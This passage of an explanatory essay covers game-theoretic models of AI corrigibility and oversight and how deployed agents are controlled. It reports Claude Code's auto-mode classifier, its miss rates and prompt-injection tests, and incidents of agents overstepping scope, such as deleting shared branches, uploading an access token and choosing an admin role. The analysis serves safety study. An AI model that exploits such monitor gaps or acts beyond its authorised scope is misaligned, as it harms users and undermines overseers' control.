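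*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that learns the controller's preferences from what she communicates. If she is not perfectly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the original model to any pattern of belief and human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

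The pattern of error matters a great deal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a fallible controller errs mostly when little is at stake. In their formula, she lets an action go ahead with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable controller. With β at 10, she errs 27 per cent of the time when the stakes are 10, but only about once in 22,000 decisions when they are 100. Anthropic's testers did not behave like this. They approved most of the planted commands, which were clearly dangerous. An agent that used this formula to predict them would ask too readily about serious actions and put too much faith in the answers.

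A designer can make an agent ask more by making it less certain about what its user wants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this also makes the agent less useful. In their simulation, a robot received an imprecise signal of what its customer wanted. It produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the imprecision of the signal. More uncertainty than that strengthened its incentive to wait but lowered the value of its work, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

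The agent's incentive to accept control may also fade as it learns. If its controller's answers raise its confidence from 70 to 99 per cent, the benefit of asking falls from 3 to 0.1. This is reasonable if the agent has learned correctly. But if its model of her wishes has a flaw that her answers didn't expose, the agent stops asking while the flaw remains. Writers on AI safety call this the problem of fully updated deference.

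Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the robot in their game can learn about the controller's wishes only from her use of the switch. If it could learn about them in other ways, it might do better to disable the switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself.

### When the agent knows something the controller doesn't

The off-switch game assumes that the controller knows everything relevant that the robot knows, which is rarely true of someone supervising an agent that has just read 40,000 files. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when each side has information that the other lacks.

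In their main example, a user wants an agent to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The agent has code that works on only one of them, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
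| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user has to decide from the version alone. She refuses on 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and approves on 2.0, where it is worth +2. Over the four cases, this policy earns an average of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.

The pair can do better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user still refuses on 1.0 and approves on 2.0. The average is now (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 7/4, which is the best they can achieve without talking. The agent therefore acts without asking her in half the cases, even though the user is perfectly rational and the agent wants only what she wants.

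The agent could solve this problem by telling her which code it has. She could then approve exactly the two good combinations, and always asking would earn (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that always asking is among the best policies if the agent can pass on everything it has observed. The same holds if the agent's observations add nothing to what the controller already knows. The overnight agent should therefore include a comparison of the two folders when it asks to overwrite the contracts.

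Giving the controller only part of the missing information can have the opposite effect. In a second version of the example, the computer runs 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or B:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Computer runs 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

In this example, giving the user more information raises the pair's average payoff and makes the agent defer less. If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the agent should always ask, which earns 1 on average. If she can see the whole number, the best policy, which earns 4/3, is for the agent to run code A without asking and ask only about code B. She can then refuse code B on version 1.0, the one disastrous combination. If the agent also asked about code A, she would have to refuse that too on version 1.0, and the average would fall to 7/6.

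Letting an agent send one additional kind of message can also change its best policy from always asking to almost never asking, as Garber and colleagues show with constructed games. They don't know how often such cases arise outside these examples. They also assume that asking carries no penalty, that the players meet only once and that the controller is rational.

Garber and colleagues argue that a controller may still object to an agent that bypasses her only when this benefits her, because the payoffs in a model may leave out some of what she cares about. The user in the file example, for instance, might accept a lower average payoff in exchange for knowing that nothing runs on her computer without her approval.

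### Making corrigibility the goal

An agent that accepts control because it is uncertain, or because asking benefits it, may stop accepting control when those conditions change. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes training models whose single overriding goal is to keep a designated person able to understand, guide, correct and stop them. Such a model would accept shutdown even if it were certain that the person was making a mistake. Its only reason to keep running would be to serve that person, so an order to shut down would override that reason.

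Their examples show that they mean this literally. An agent that finds a refrigerator door open should close it, since spoiled food can't be restored, and then tell its owner in case the door was open on purpose. An agent told to throw away everything in the pantry fails the test if it gives the unexpired tins to a food bank, because it is pursuing something other than its owner's control. An agent that refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust fails for the same reason.

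The last example is the strongest argument against the proposal, because an agent with no other values is only as good as the person who controls it. Potham and Harms respond by proposing qualifications for controllers, audits, legal liability, and technical limits that block some harmful actions no matter who orders them. Those limits would also be a form of control over the controller, and somebody would have to set them.

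Potham and Harms also suggest that corrigibility could reinforce itself, because a mostly corrigible agent would want its controller to find and fix its remaining faults. The paper reports no experimental results for this hypothesis, but it sets out a research programme that would test whether corrigibility survives as models grow from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters.

Other researchers have tried to build corrigibility into the agent's mathematical goal while letting it pursue other things as well. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) adds a safety layer to an agent that maximises a fixed goal, and proves that the layer removes the agent's incentive to resist changes to that goal. The agent also gains an incentive to protect the main parts of the layer. The proof covers a large set of "non-hostile universes", and Holtman warns that strong enough forces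 in a hostile universe could break the layer.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces the single goal with five, in strict order of priority: deferring to the controller, preserving her access to the off switch, telling the truth, having little impact on the surroundings, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no success at a lower goal can make up for a failure at a higher one. For example, if everything below deference can add at most 100 points and failing to defer loses 1,000, the agent never has a reason to trade deference for the task. This only works if the task reward has an upper limit. Schermerhorn and Scheutz's robot had no such protection, so a sufficiently urgent task could outrank obedience.

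Nayebi proves that an agent with these goals is corrigible in the one-round game with private information. In the file-deletion example, it would always ask. If it couldn't tell the user which code it had, it would earn 1 instead of 7/4, and the 3/4 it loses is part of the cost of control. A further proof covers agents that take many steps and create other agents. It allows for small errors in the agent's learned goals and in its planning, and puts an upper limit on the probability that the agent violates any of the safety properties.

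Nayebi shows that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent will ever stop being corrigible after an attacker has modified it. It is possible to verify whether the agent remains corrigible over a fixed number of steps.

These designs address the objection that an agent stops being willing to ask once it becomes confident. Developers still have to get the goal into a language model and confirm that it is there, and a record of good behaviour can't fully confirm it. A goal of deferring also doesn't determine how often the agent should interrupt its controller, since an agent that asked about every file would meet that goal perfectly but be nearly useless.

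### Play or ask, trust or oversee

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, treat the amount of oversight as something that the agent and the controller settle between them over many steps. They start with a trained agent and leave it unchanged. At each step it proposes an action, and an added layer decides whether to play, which means going ahead, or to ask. At the same moment the controller decides whether to trust or to oversee. ("Trust" here is the name of a move: she lets the proposal through without looking.)

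| | Controller trusts | Controller oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The proposed action goes ahead | The controller approves it, replaces it or shuts the agent down |

The controller affects what happens only if the agent asks and she oversees. The two choose at the same time because a person often has to decide whether to pay attention before she knows whether anything will need it. The off-switch game is a one-step special case in which the controller always oversees and can only approve the action or shut the agent down.

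In general, an agent in such a game could benefit from autonomy while making the controller worse off. Overman and Bayati rule this out by assuming that the game is a potential game. In a potential game, whenever one player alone changes policy, that player's value changes by exactly as much as a single quantity, the potential, which is the same for both players. A standard example is a game in which drivers choose between roads that slow down as they fill up. The simplest case is a team game, where both players receive the same reward and their shared value is the potential.

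If Φ stands for the potential, the definition allows us to write

agent's value = Φ + X

controller's value = Φ + Y

where X depends only on the controller's policy and Y only on the agent's. X can't depend on the agent's policy, because then a change in that policy would change the agent's value by a different amount from Φ. The same reasoning applies to Y and the controller.

Overman and Bayati also assume that Y does not fall when the agent switches from asking to playing, which they call the ask-burden assumption. This means that the controller does not benefit from being asked, apart from the effects that Φ already includes.

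Their Theorem 1 states that if the agent does at least as well by playing as by asking at some step, the controller also does at least as well when the agent plays. In the proof, the controller's policy stays fixed and the agent switches from asking to playing at that step only. Because the controller's policy is fixed, X does not change, and since the agent's value does not fall, Φ does not fall. Y does not fall either, by the ask-burden assumption. The controller's value is the sum of Φ and Y, so it does not fall.

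For example, suppose the agent gains 2 by settling the contracts without asking, so Φ rises by 2. If a question would have taken attention worth 1 to the employee, and Y accounts for that attention, Y rises by 1 and she gains 3. But if she would have learned something worth 5 from the question, Y falls by 5 and she loses 3. The ask-burden assumption excludes this last case.

The theorem compares playing with asking while holding the controller's behaviour fixed, so it protects her less than it may seem to. If she approves everything without looking, a disastrous action happens whether or not the agent asks. Playing then does her no more harm than asking would, and it spares her a useless question.

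### The least oversight that is still safe

Overman and Bayati use a team game for their stronger results. The agent and the controller both lose a large amount whenever the agent carries out an unsafe action, and a small amount whenever the agent asks or the controller oversees. A designer therefore needs a list of unsafe actions and an estimate of how burdensome asking and overseeing are, but doesn't need to know the agent's original goal.

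Theorem 2 concerns pairs of policies that never lead to an unsafe action. If any exist, one of them has the lowest expected cost of asking and overseeing, and neither player can lower that cost alone without making the pair unsafe. This is because the players lose reward only through asking and overseeing as long as nothing unsafe happens, so the safe pair with the lowest cost also has the highest shared reward among safe pairs. If one player could raise that reward with a safe change, the result would be a safe pair with an even lower cost, which is impossible.

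The theorem shows that a good arrangement exists, but not that the players will find it. When each player in a potential game keeps improving its own policy, learning settles close to an equilibrium, a point where neither can gain by changing alone. There may be more than one. With the costs from Overman and Bayati's first experiment, a single step that would take the agent into danger has these shared rewards:

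| | Controller trusts | Controller oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

Asking and overseeing is by far the best pair of choices, but playing and trusting is also an equilibrium. If the controller never oversees, asking loses 0.1 and gains nothing. The same is true of overseeing if the agent never asks. The players can easily leave this equilibrium in this example, because asking becomes the better choice once the controller oversees more than once in 500 times. Leaving would be harder if asking lost more or the harm were smaller. A controller who had grown tired of overseeing could then teach the agent not to ask, which would give her even less reason to oversee.

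Safety may also come at the expense of the task. Theorem 3 limits this loss. Let γ be the discount factor, a number below 1 that says how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. Suppose each correction lowers the value the original agent could expect from its task by at most ε. Even if the controller corrected every step, the total loss would be at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε ÷ (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.99, the bound is 100 times ε. If one correction can lose 0.2 points, the bound is 20 points, which is of little use for a task worth 10. The actual loss will usually be much smaller if corrections are rare. The bound also doesn't cover a controller who shuts the agent down, unless stopping would have been almost as good as continuing.

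### Two experiments

Overman and Bayati first tested the game on a simulated 10-by-12 grid. They trained an agent to reach a goal by the quickest corridors, then put lava across its route in three places. The agent had not encountered lava in training and would have gone straight through it. The simulated controller could detect lava but had no information about the route to the goal, so when the agent asked and the controller oversaw, the system took a random safe step.

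At first, both players intervened at about half of all steps, and about 15 per cent of runs or steps involved lava (the paper gives a "violation rate" without specifying which). Within 2,500 rounds of training, violations fell to zero. Intervention fell to 28.2 per cent, and the agent still reached the goal. The controller could therefore make the agent safe without being able to do the agent's job. That is encouraging, but a person who had to intervene at more than a quarter of all steps would have little time for other work.

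In a variation, each player was penalised only for its own moves, and the penalty for overseeing was ten times the penalty for asking. The agent then asked at about 40 per cent of steps, the controller oversaw at about 32 per cent, and there were again no violations.

The main experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant works with tools such as email, file storage and payment services. Claude Opus 4.5 converted each scenario into a series of steps, some safe and some risky. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model played the agent and the controller. Overman and Bayati trained them separately on 114 scenarios with the shared reward, and tested them on the other 30.

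In one scenario, a user is having a party at eight and asks the assistant to give smart-lock access to everyone she invited by email. It is unclear which emails count as invitations, and she has not said when access should end. Going ahead without checking has an 80 per cent chance of losing 40 points when choosing the guests and a 75 per cent chance of losing 40 points when setting the end time. Asking and overseeing each deduct 3 points, and finishing the job earns up to 30.

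If the players never check, they can expect −32. If they check every step, they can expect about −18, because the checks cost more than the job is worth. If they check only the two doubtful steps, they can expect between 10.5 and 12.6. (Overman and Bayati give about 21, but that figure appears to charge for one check instead of two and to leave out a 30 per cent chance that the job stops at the guest list.)

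The trained models learned to check selectively. These are averages over ten training runs, with approximate starting rates:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks at risky steps | 85% | 99.4% |
| Controller oversees at risky steps | 85% | 99.8% |
| Agent asks at safe steps | 40–50% | 3.9% |
| Controller oversees at safe steps | 40–50% | 2.7% |

A table in the paper's appendix gives 99.2 per cent instead of 99.4, a trivial difference. More importantly, the appendix describes the ten runs as "successful", with no indication of whether there were others. If some runs ended with both players ignoring the risks, the averages would not show it.

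The models were already cautious at risky steps before training, partly because their prompts told them to ask or oversee when a task was ambiguous, risky or irreversible. If the two models chose independently, training still raised the share of risky steps at which both intervened from about 72 per cent to 99 per cent. The largest change was that they intervened less often at safe steps.

### How far the results carry over to people

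A language model played the role of the human in the main experiment. It was built on the same underlying model as the agent, received almost the same description of each step, and was not subject to fatigue. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that tests with people remain to be done.

Oversight also never failed in these scenarios, so the result was a safe step whenever the agent asked and the controller oversaw. At the guest list, a check carries a penalty of 6 points and prevents an expected loss of 32. A controller who caught only 13.6 per cent of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, would prevent a loss of about 4.4, so the check would not be worth making. The experiment shows that two models can learn when to use a reliable check, but not that such a check is available.

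Noticing a problem was also easier than in real work. At the second risky step, both models received a description stating that the user had given no end time. Agents in *AM-Bench* had to notice missing limits themselves, and they rarely asked about them.

The shared reward assumes much of the alignment that the theory is supposed to deliver. If the agent and the controller receive the same reward, anything that benefits one obviously benefits the other, and Theorem 1 adds nothing. Overman and Bayati do show that a weaker guarantee survives when the rewards differ. If each player's reward departs from a common one by at most κ per step, an agent that gains by playing instead of asking can lower the controller's value by no more than

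4κ ÷ (1 − γ)

In the grid with unequal costs, κ was 0.5. With γ at 0.99, the limit is 200 points, which equals the penalty for walking into lava four times. The players avoided the lava, but this guarantee would have allowed a much worse result.

The controller also can't override an agent that plays. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study what makes an agent ask when nobody can force it to. The arrangement's safety therefore depends on the agent's willingness to ask and its ability to recognise danger. A real controller can often do more, such as withhold permission to overwrite files.

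The ask-burden assumption doesn't fit everyone either. An employee may learn how her company stores its contracts from an agent's questions, and so get better at supervising the agent. The students who tried OpenClaw wanted to see an email before it went to their professor, even if it was good. In a team game, a designer can include such benefits in the shared reward. Otherwise, an agent may gain by not asking while its controller loses.

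Finally, both players in the Oversight Game have the same information about the state of the task. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives each of them something the other doesn't know. In the main example, a warehouse robot is about to pull an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the load will fall. The operator can't see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30 per cent. A safe retrieval is worth 430 to her and a hazardous one −840, so on average she expects

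0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

She would therefore let the robot go ahead even if it asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and would change nothing, so the robot doesn't ask, and the load falls. Unlike a real robot, the one in this model can't refuse to act, but the failure of communication is realistic. The operator was reasonable given what she knew, and the robot correctly predicted what she would do.

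The remedy is a shared understanding, set in advance, that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator then takes the question as a warning and stops the robot. Tong calculates that this arrangement gains an average of 96 points over never asking. If the two work together over many rounds, the operator may also come to suspect a hazard from how the robot's earlier actions turned out, or because the robot asks as a credible signal of danger, in which case she starts to oversee one round later.

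An agent's question can work as a warning only if the agent rarely asks needlessly. In a task with eight safe steps and two risky ones, only about a third of the agent's questions would concern a risky step at the rates Overman and Bayati measured before training. At the rates they measured after training, about 86 per cent would, so a controller would have much better reason to read them.

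## How deployed AI agents are given and denied autonomy

The agent in the Oversight Game could act without asking, and its controller had no way to override it. Companies that sell AI agents rarely give them that much freedom. They usually combine a written scope, a sandbox, permission rules, an automated check on risky actions, a way to pass hard cases to a person, and a review of the finished work. Each of these controls inconveniences the user, who may spend an hour on settings or find that a job stopped overnight.

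### What developers tell their models about acting unasked

An agent's written scope comes partly from the user's instructions and partly from the developer. The developer publishes a description of how its models should behave and trains them to follow it. OpenAI's description is the *Model Spec*. Anthropic published its own, *Claude's Constitution*, in January 2026.

The late-2025 *Model Spec* allows an agent to do highly autonomous work only within an agreed scope. The scope should specify which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which systems it may change, what side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. It should also set an end point, after which the agent stops unless someone renews the scope. An agent that needs a broader scope must request it and wait for explicit approval.

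Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgement. Its constitution says that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task, and encourages Claude to reduce the delay, for example by posing a question while it keeps working or by making a choice that is easy to reverse. But Claude should be especially careful before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the time. This guidance resembles the act-or-ask rule but doesn't use numbers.

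OpenAI similarly says that an agent should keep side effects few, visible and reversible, for instance by backing up a file. If the agent is unsure about a serious side effect and the user doesn't answer, it may be right to end the task in a safe state. An agent working overnight that followed either document would probably keep both contracts folders and report the clash in the morning.

The two documents differ more on whether autonomy should grow with trust. Anthropic expects to give its models more autonomy as its trust in them improves, although it regards giving them irrevocable high-stakes power as a much bigger step. The *Model Spec* requires explicit approval for a wider scope, so a good record helps only if it persuades the person who gives that approval.

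These documents influence training, but they can't stop an action while the agent is running, and a product's settings can work against them. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code's auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, unless the user's prompt relies on them. The agent then resolves more ambiguities itself, and the other layers have to catch its bad guesses.

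Writing the user's part of the written scope takes time and careful wording. In auto mode, if a user tells Claude not to publish its changes, the automated check blocks any attempt until she lifts the ban. But the check finds the ban by rereading the conversation each time, so the ban can be lost when the software compresses the conversation. Permission has to be more precise than a ban, because telling Claude it "can force-push" (overwrite a project's shared history) changes nothing unless she also names the branch it may overwrite.

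### Sandboxes and permission rules

A sandbox limits what an agent's commands can reach, whatever the agent is trying to do. In Claude Code, sandboxed commands have no network access by default. The agent names the sites a command needs, and approval gives only that command access to them. A sandbox takes work to set up, but it can save the user a great deal of attention afterwards. Anthropic has reported that its own sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 per cent, a figure cited in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026).

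When auto mode first appeared, Willison argued that coding agents should run in a sandbox by default. He trusts fixed limits on files and network connections more than an AI-based check, because such limits work the same way every time. But they allow good and bad actions alike inside the area they leave open, such as the new server the overnight agent has to write to.

Permission rules let a user allow a type of command, forbid it, or have the agent ask each time. In Claude Code, a user's prohibitions apply even in the mode that skips the other checks. At the driverless-vehicle company Nuro, engineers forbid the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and everything in it.

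Writing good rules is tedious, and many users write very loose ones. According to Anthropic, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users in June 2026 had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent allowed whole programming languages, such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a program can do almost anything a command can. A user who writes such a rule to avoid interruptions also gives up the chance to review the most dangerous actions. Auto mode therefore suspends these rules while it is on.

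### An automated check in the user's place

Anthropic released auto mode for Claude Code as a research preview in March 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that users can't start a large task and walk away if they are prompted for every file change and shell command. On 14 August the company made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions. Its documentation now lists auto mode as the starting mode for terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that use its configuration for US health-privacy law. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps a week later, on the same three subscriptions. Users can switch back to manual approval, and administrators can turn auto mode off.

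In auto mode, if one of the user's rules covers an action, that rule normally determines what happens. Otherwise, the agent may read files and edit most files in its project folder without a check. Anthropic exempts those edits because programmers keep earlier versions of their files and can review the changes later. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project folder and the launch of another agent. If the overnight agent tried to overwrite the contracts with a shell command, the classifier would check the command.

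The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. In the first, it answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. An action that passes goes ahead at once. If the first stage flags the action, the second stage examines the same material, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. Most actions need only the first stage, which reduces delay and computing costs.

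Both stages must decide whether the user authorised the action, a stricter test than whether it would help with her request. A user who says "clean up my branches" has not authorised the agent to delete a whole batch of them. If she says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the cancellation, because that job may belong to someone else.

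Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that a mistaken agent can't talk it into approving an action. It also withholds most of what the agent has read, because a web page or file might contain hostile instructions. Without that material, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found a job's name in a list or invented it. In Anthropic's tests, though, the classifier was worse at spotting overreaching actions when it had the extra text.

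The check adds a short delay to each action it reviews. Customers on some business plans also pay for the computing it uses.

### How often the check is wrong

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Safe actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Data leaks missed |
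|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 19 in 20 false alarms but lets through a larger number of dangerous actions. If an agent submitted 500 safe actions in a night, the two stages together would refuse about two of them. The first stage alone would refuse more than forty, and the user might well turn the check off.

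The 17 per cent is a rough estimate based on about nine misses in 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone later flagged, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, the user might have approved something similar earlier, or asked for a result without agreeing to that method.

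We can put these rates into the act-or-ask formula as a catch rate d of 0.83 and a false-refusal rate f of 0.004. In the earlier example, where a wrong overwrite loses 400, submitting the overwrite to the classifier is worth about 8.4 before subtracting for delay and computing. Asking the attentive employee was worth 7.8. She catches slightly more errors, but she also refuses more good actions, and her time is worth more than the classifier's running time.

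That comparison holds only if the classifier is as good at judging contracts as it was at judging the 52 actions. To test it, Ji and colleagues wrote 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for four kinds of maintenance work, such as cancelling old jobs and deleting stored files. The requests varied in how specific they were, how many items they might cover and how much harm a mistake could do. For each request, the researchers had a list of the items the user had authorised the agent to change.

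Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted the work in isolated copies of the systems. It tried to make 253 changes, of which 142 went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through, a miss rate of 81 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 74 to 87). This figure covers all of auto mode, including file edits that never reach the classifier. Ji and colleagues caution that it does not contradict Anthropic's 17 per cent, because their test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side. They ran the test in April 2026. Anthropic has since changed the classifier and does not appear to have published a reply.

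The contracts clash is probably closer to this test than to an obviously destructive command. Overwriting one folder looks routine, and whether it is wrong depends on which folder the employee meant. So although the classifier caught 89 per cent of the planted commands in Anthropic's study of testers, that figure is a poor guide to how well it would do here.

Other tests used artificial attacks, which the safety company Apollo Research inserted into records of real coding work. Anthropic used the results to strengthen the classifier, whose miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic had never seen some of these attacks, so the improvement did not come only from patching known examples.

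Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. None of the 720 attempts, made up of 72 scenarios run ten times each, succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. If each scenario counts once, the success rate for similar attacks could still be as high as about 4 per cent, and an attacker who keeps trying needs to succeed only once. Willison worries more about prompt injection than about accidental damage, and says he would be delighted if the claim proved true.

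### When the check refuses

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After a false alarm, the agent can therefore usually try again without abandoning the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the action. Users can't change either limit.

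This limit protects against an agent that keeps trying to do something it shouldn't, but it depends on someone being there to answer. If the overnight agent were running in an ordinary session and reached its third refusal at 3 a.m., it would wait until the employee woke up. Some sessions have no screen on which the agent can ask. Anthropic originally had Claude Code shut down such a session at the limit. According to its current documentation, the agent skips the blocked action and carries on with the rest. That suits a file move better, because the agent can still copy thousands of other files. Carrying on is less reassuring if the refusals were a sign that the agent had misunderstood the whole job.

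The check can also fail to return a decision, for instance because the server times out. Claude Code then blocks the action instead of letting it run unreviewed. This blocks some good actions during a fault, but the user knows that the fault can't silently switch the check off.

Other companies have different rules for when to involve a person. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describe the rules for Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. It asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Amazon's agent service lets a developer choose between a simple confirmation and a full handover, in which the person can change the details of an action before it runs.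 A handover takes more of the person's time but lets them correct a nearly right action instead of refusing it.

### What people still check for themselves

Reviewing an agent's work after it finishes lets the user choose when to do it. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro who started an agent at ten at night. The agent worked until five and left three proposed code changes for him to read in the morning. This approach suits tasks with a clear measure of success, such as reducing a program's memory use, because the agent can test its own progress and its changes take effect only after someone accepts them.

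Later review can't prevent any of the agent's actions, though, and the person has to understand a whole night's work at once, including choices that depended on earlier ones. Some developers are trying to make the agent's actions easier to reverse as well as to read. Bengio and colleagues report that Google Cloud has proposed grouping actions into bundles that a user can undo together. If the overnight agent's handling of the contracts were one bundle, the employee could reverse it without disturbing the other 39,000 or so files. But undoing a bundle wouldn't recall any emails the agent had sent.

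Vorwerck's interviews suggest that even enthusiastic users keep some decisions for themselves. The Nuro engineer goes back to approving actions by hand when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. An engineer at Gusto does the same when an agent works on live systems, and weighs the time he saves against how bad a mistake would be. A manager at the health company Garner configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

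Anthropic selected these customers to promote auto mode, so they can't show how a typical user behaves. Their exceptions are still informative, because Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate them in an advertisement. The customers make exceptions when a mistake would be hard to undo or would affect someone who never agreed to use the agent. Anthropic also advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

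### What exceeding scope has cost

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code on a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning the model took initiative its user hadn't intended.

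The company also describes actions that auto mode stopped. During one long session, Claude tried to end processes across about two thousand groups of running programs and prepared deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. In another case, a user asked for read-only access to billing records, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Anthropic selected these examples, but they show how large a loss an agent can cause during an ordinary task.

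A developer may also have to withdraw a model that does not stay within its scope. In July 2026 OpenAI paused a model designed for long-running tasks, then restored it. In September it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Reuters summarised in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

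Shelving a model to control it means giving up a lot. Outsiders can't judge whether that was justified without knowing how often and how seriously the model overstepped. But a developer deciding whether to release a model has to weigh the risk differently from a user deciding whether to allow one overwrite, because the same fault would reach all the model's users at once, including those who have no backups and don't usually check its work.

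### How much autonomy the rules should allow

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risk to people rises as they give up more control. The researchers rank systems from simple programs to agents that can write and run their own code beyond any limits set in advance. They want developers to stop short of that last kind and build agents that people keep some control over.

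One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when US warning computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews went to their aircraft, but people compared the warning with other systems and found the error. If a fully autonomous system had been in charge, that comparison might never have happened. The example supports human control where a single mistake would be catastrophic and a person has independent evidence to consult. It is a much weaker argument for human control of an agent that reorganises files on a server with a backup.

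In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action. It argues that such rules would slow agents down without necessarily making them safer, and that what matters is whether people can see what an agent is doing and step in effectively. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits commercially from this position. But its experiment with 1,053 testers supports the argument, because approval is a weak check when people give it almost every time.

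The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Mitchell and colleagues do not ask for approval of every action, and Anthropic does not propose removing all limits. The evidence on approval fatigue comes from frequent prompts about mostly harmless commands, so it doesn't show that people would be equally careless with one request a week about an irreversible action. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions could avoid much of the fatigue. But Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so a rare request would still need to make the danger clear.

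Bengio and colleagues recommend a middle course they call graduated autonomy. People would approve actions at certain points, depending on how risky and reversible the actions are, and the requirements would loosen as an agent proved reliable. They cite Singapore's framework for AI agents, which lists four reasons to involve a person: high stakes, irreversibility, unusual behaviour, and a limit the user has set. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the consensus, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

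The recommendation is sensible, but Bengio and colleagues do not say how much reliability an agent must demonstrate before a requirement is relaxed, which is the hardest number to set. By the earlier calculation, it could be about a thousand clean trials or several hundred thousand, depending on the stakes. If a regulator required "demonstrated reliability" without giving a figure, each company would choose its own. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that governance is lagging behind the way companies already grant autonomy.

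Existing law focuses on the power to intervene. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system and override its output. A Chinese framework calls for "one-click control" of highly autonomous systems. Singapore's guidance on OpenClaw recommends placing the off switch where the agent cannot tamper with it. A working off switch is compatible with all three positions in the dispute, but it does little to stop something as fast as the developer's cleanup script.
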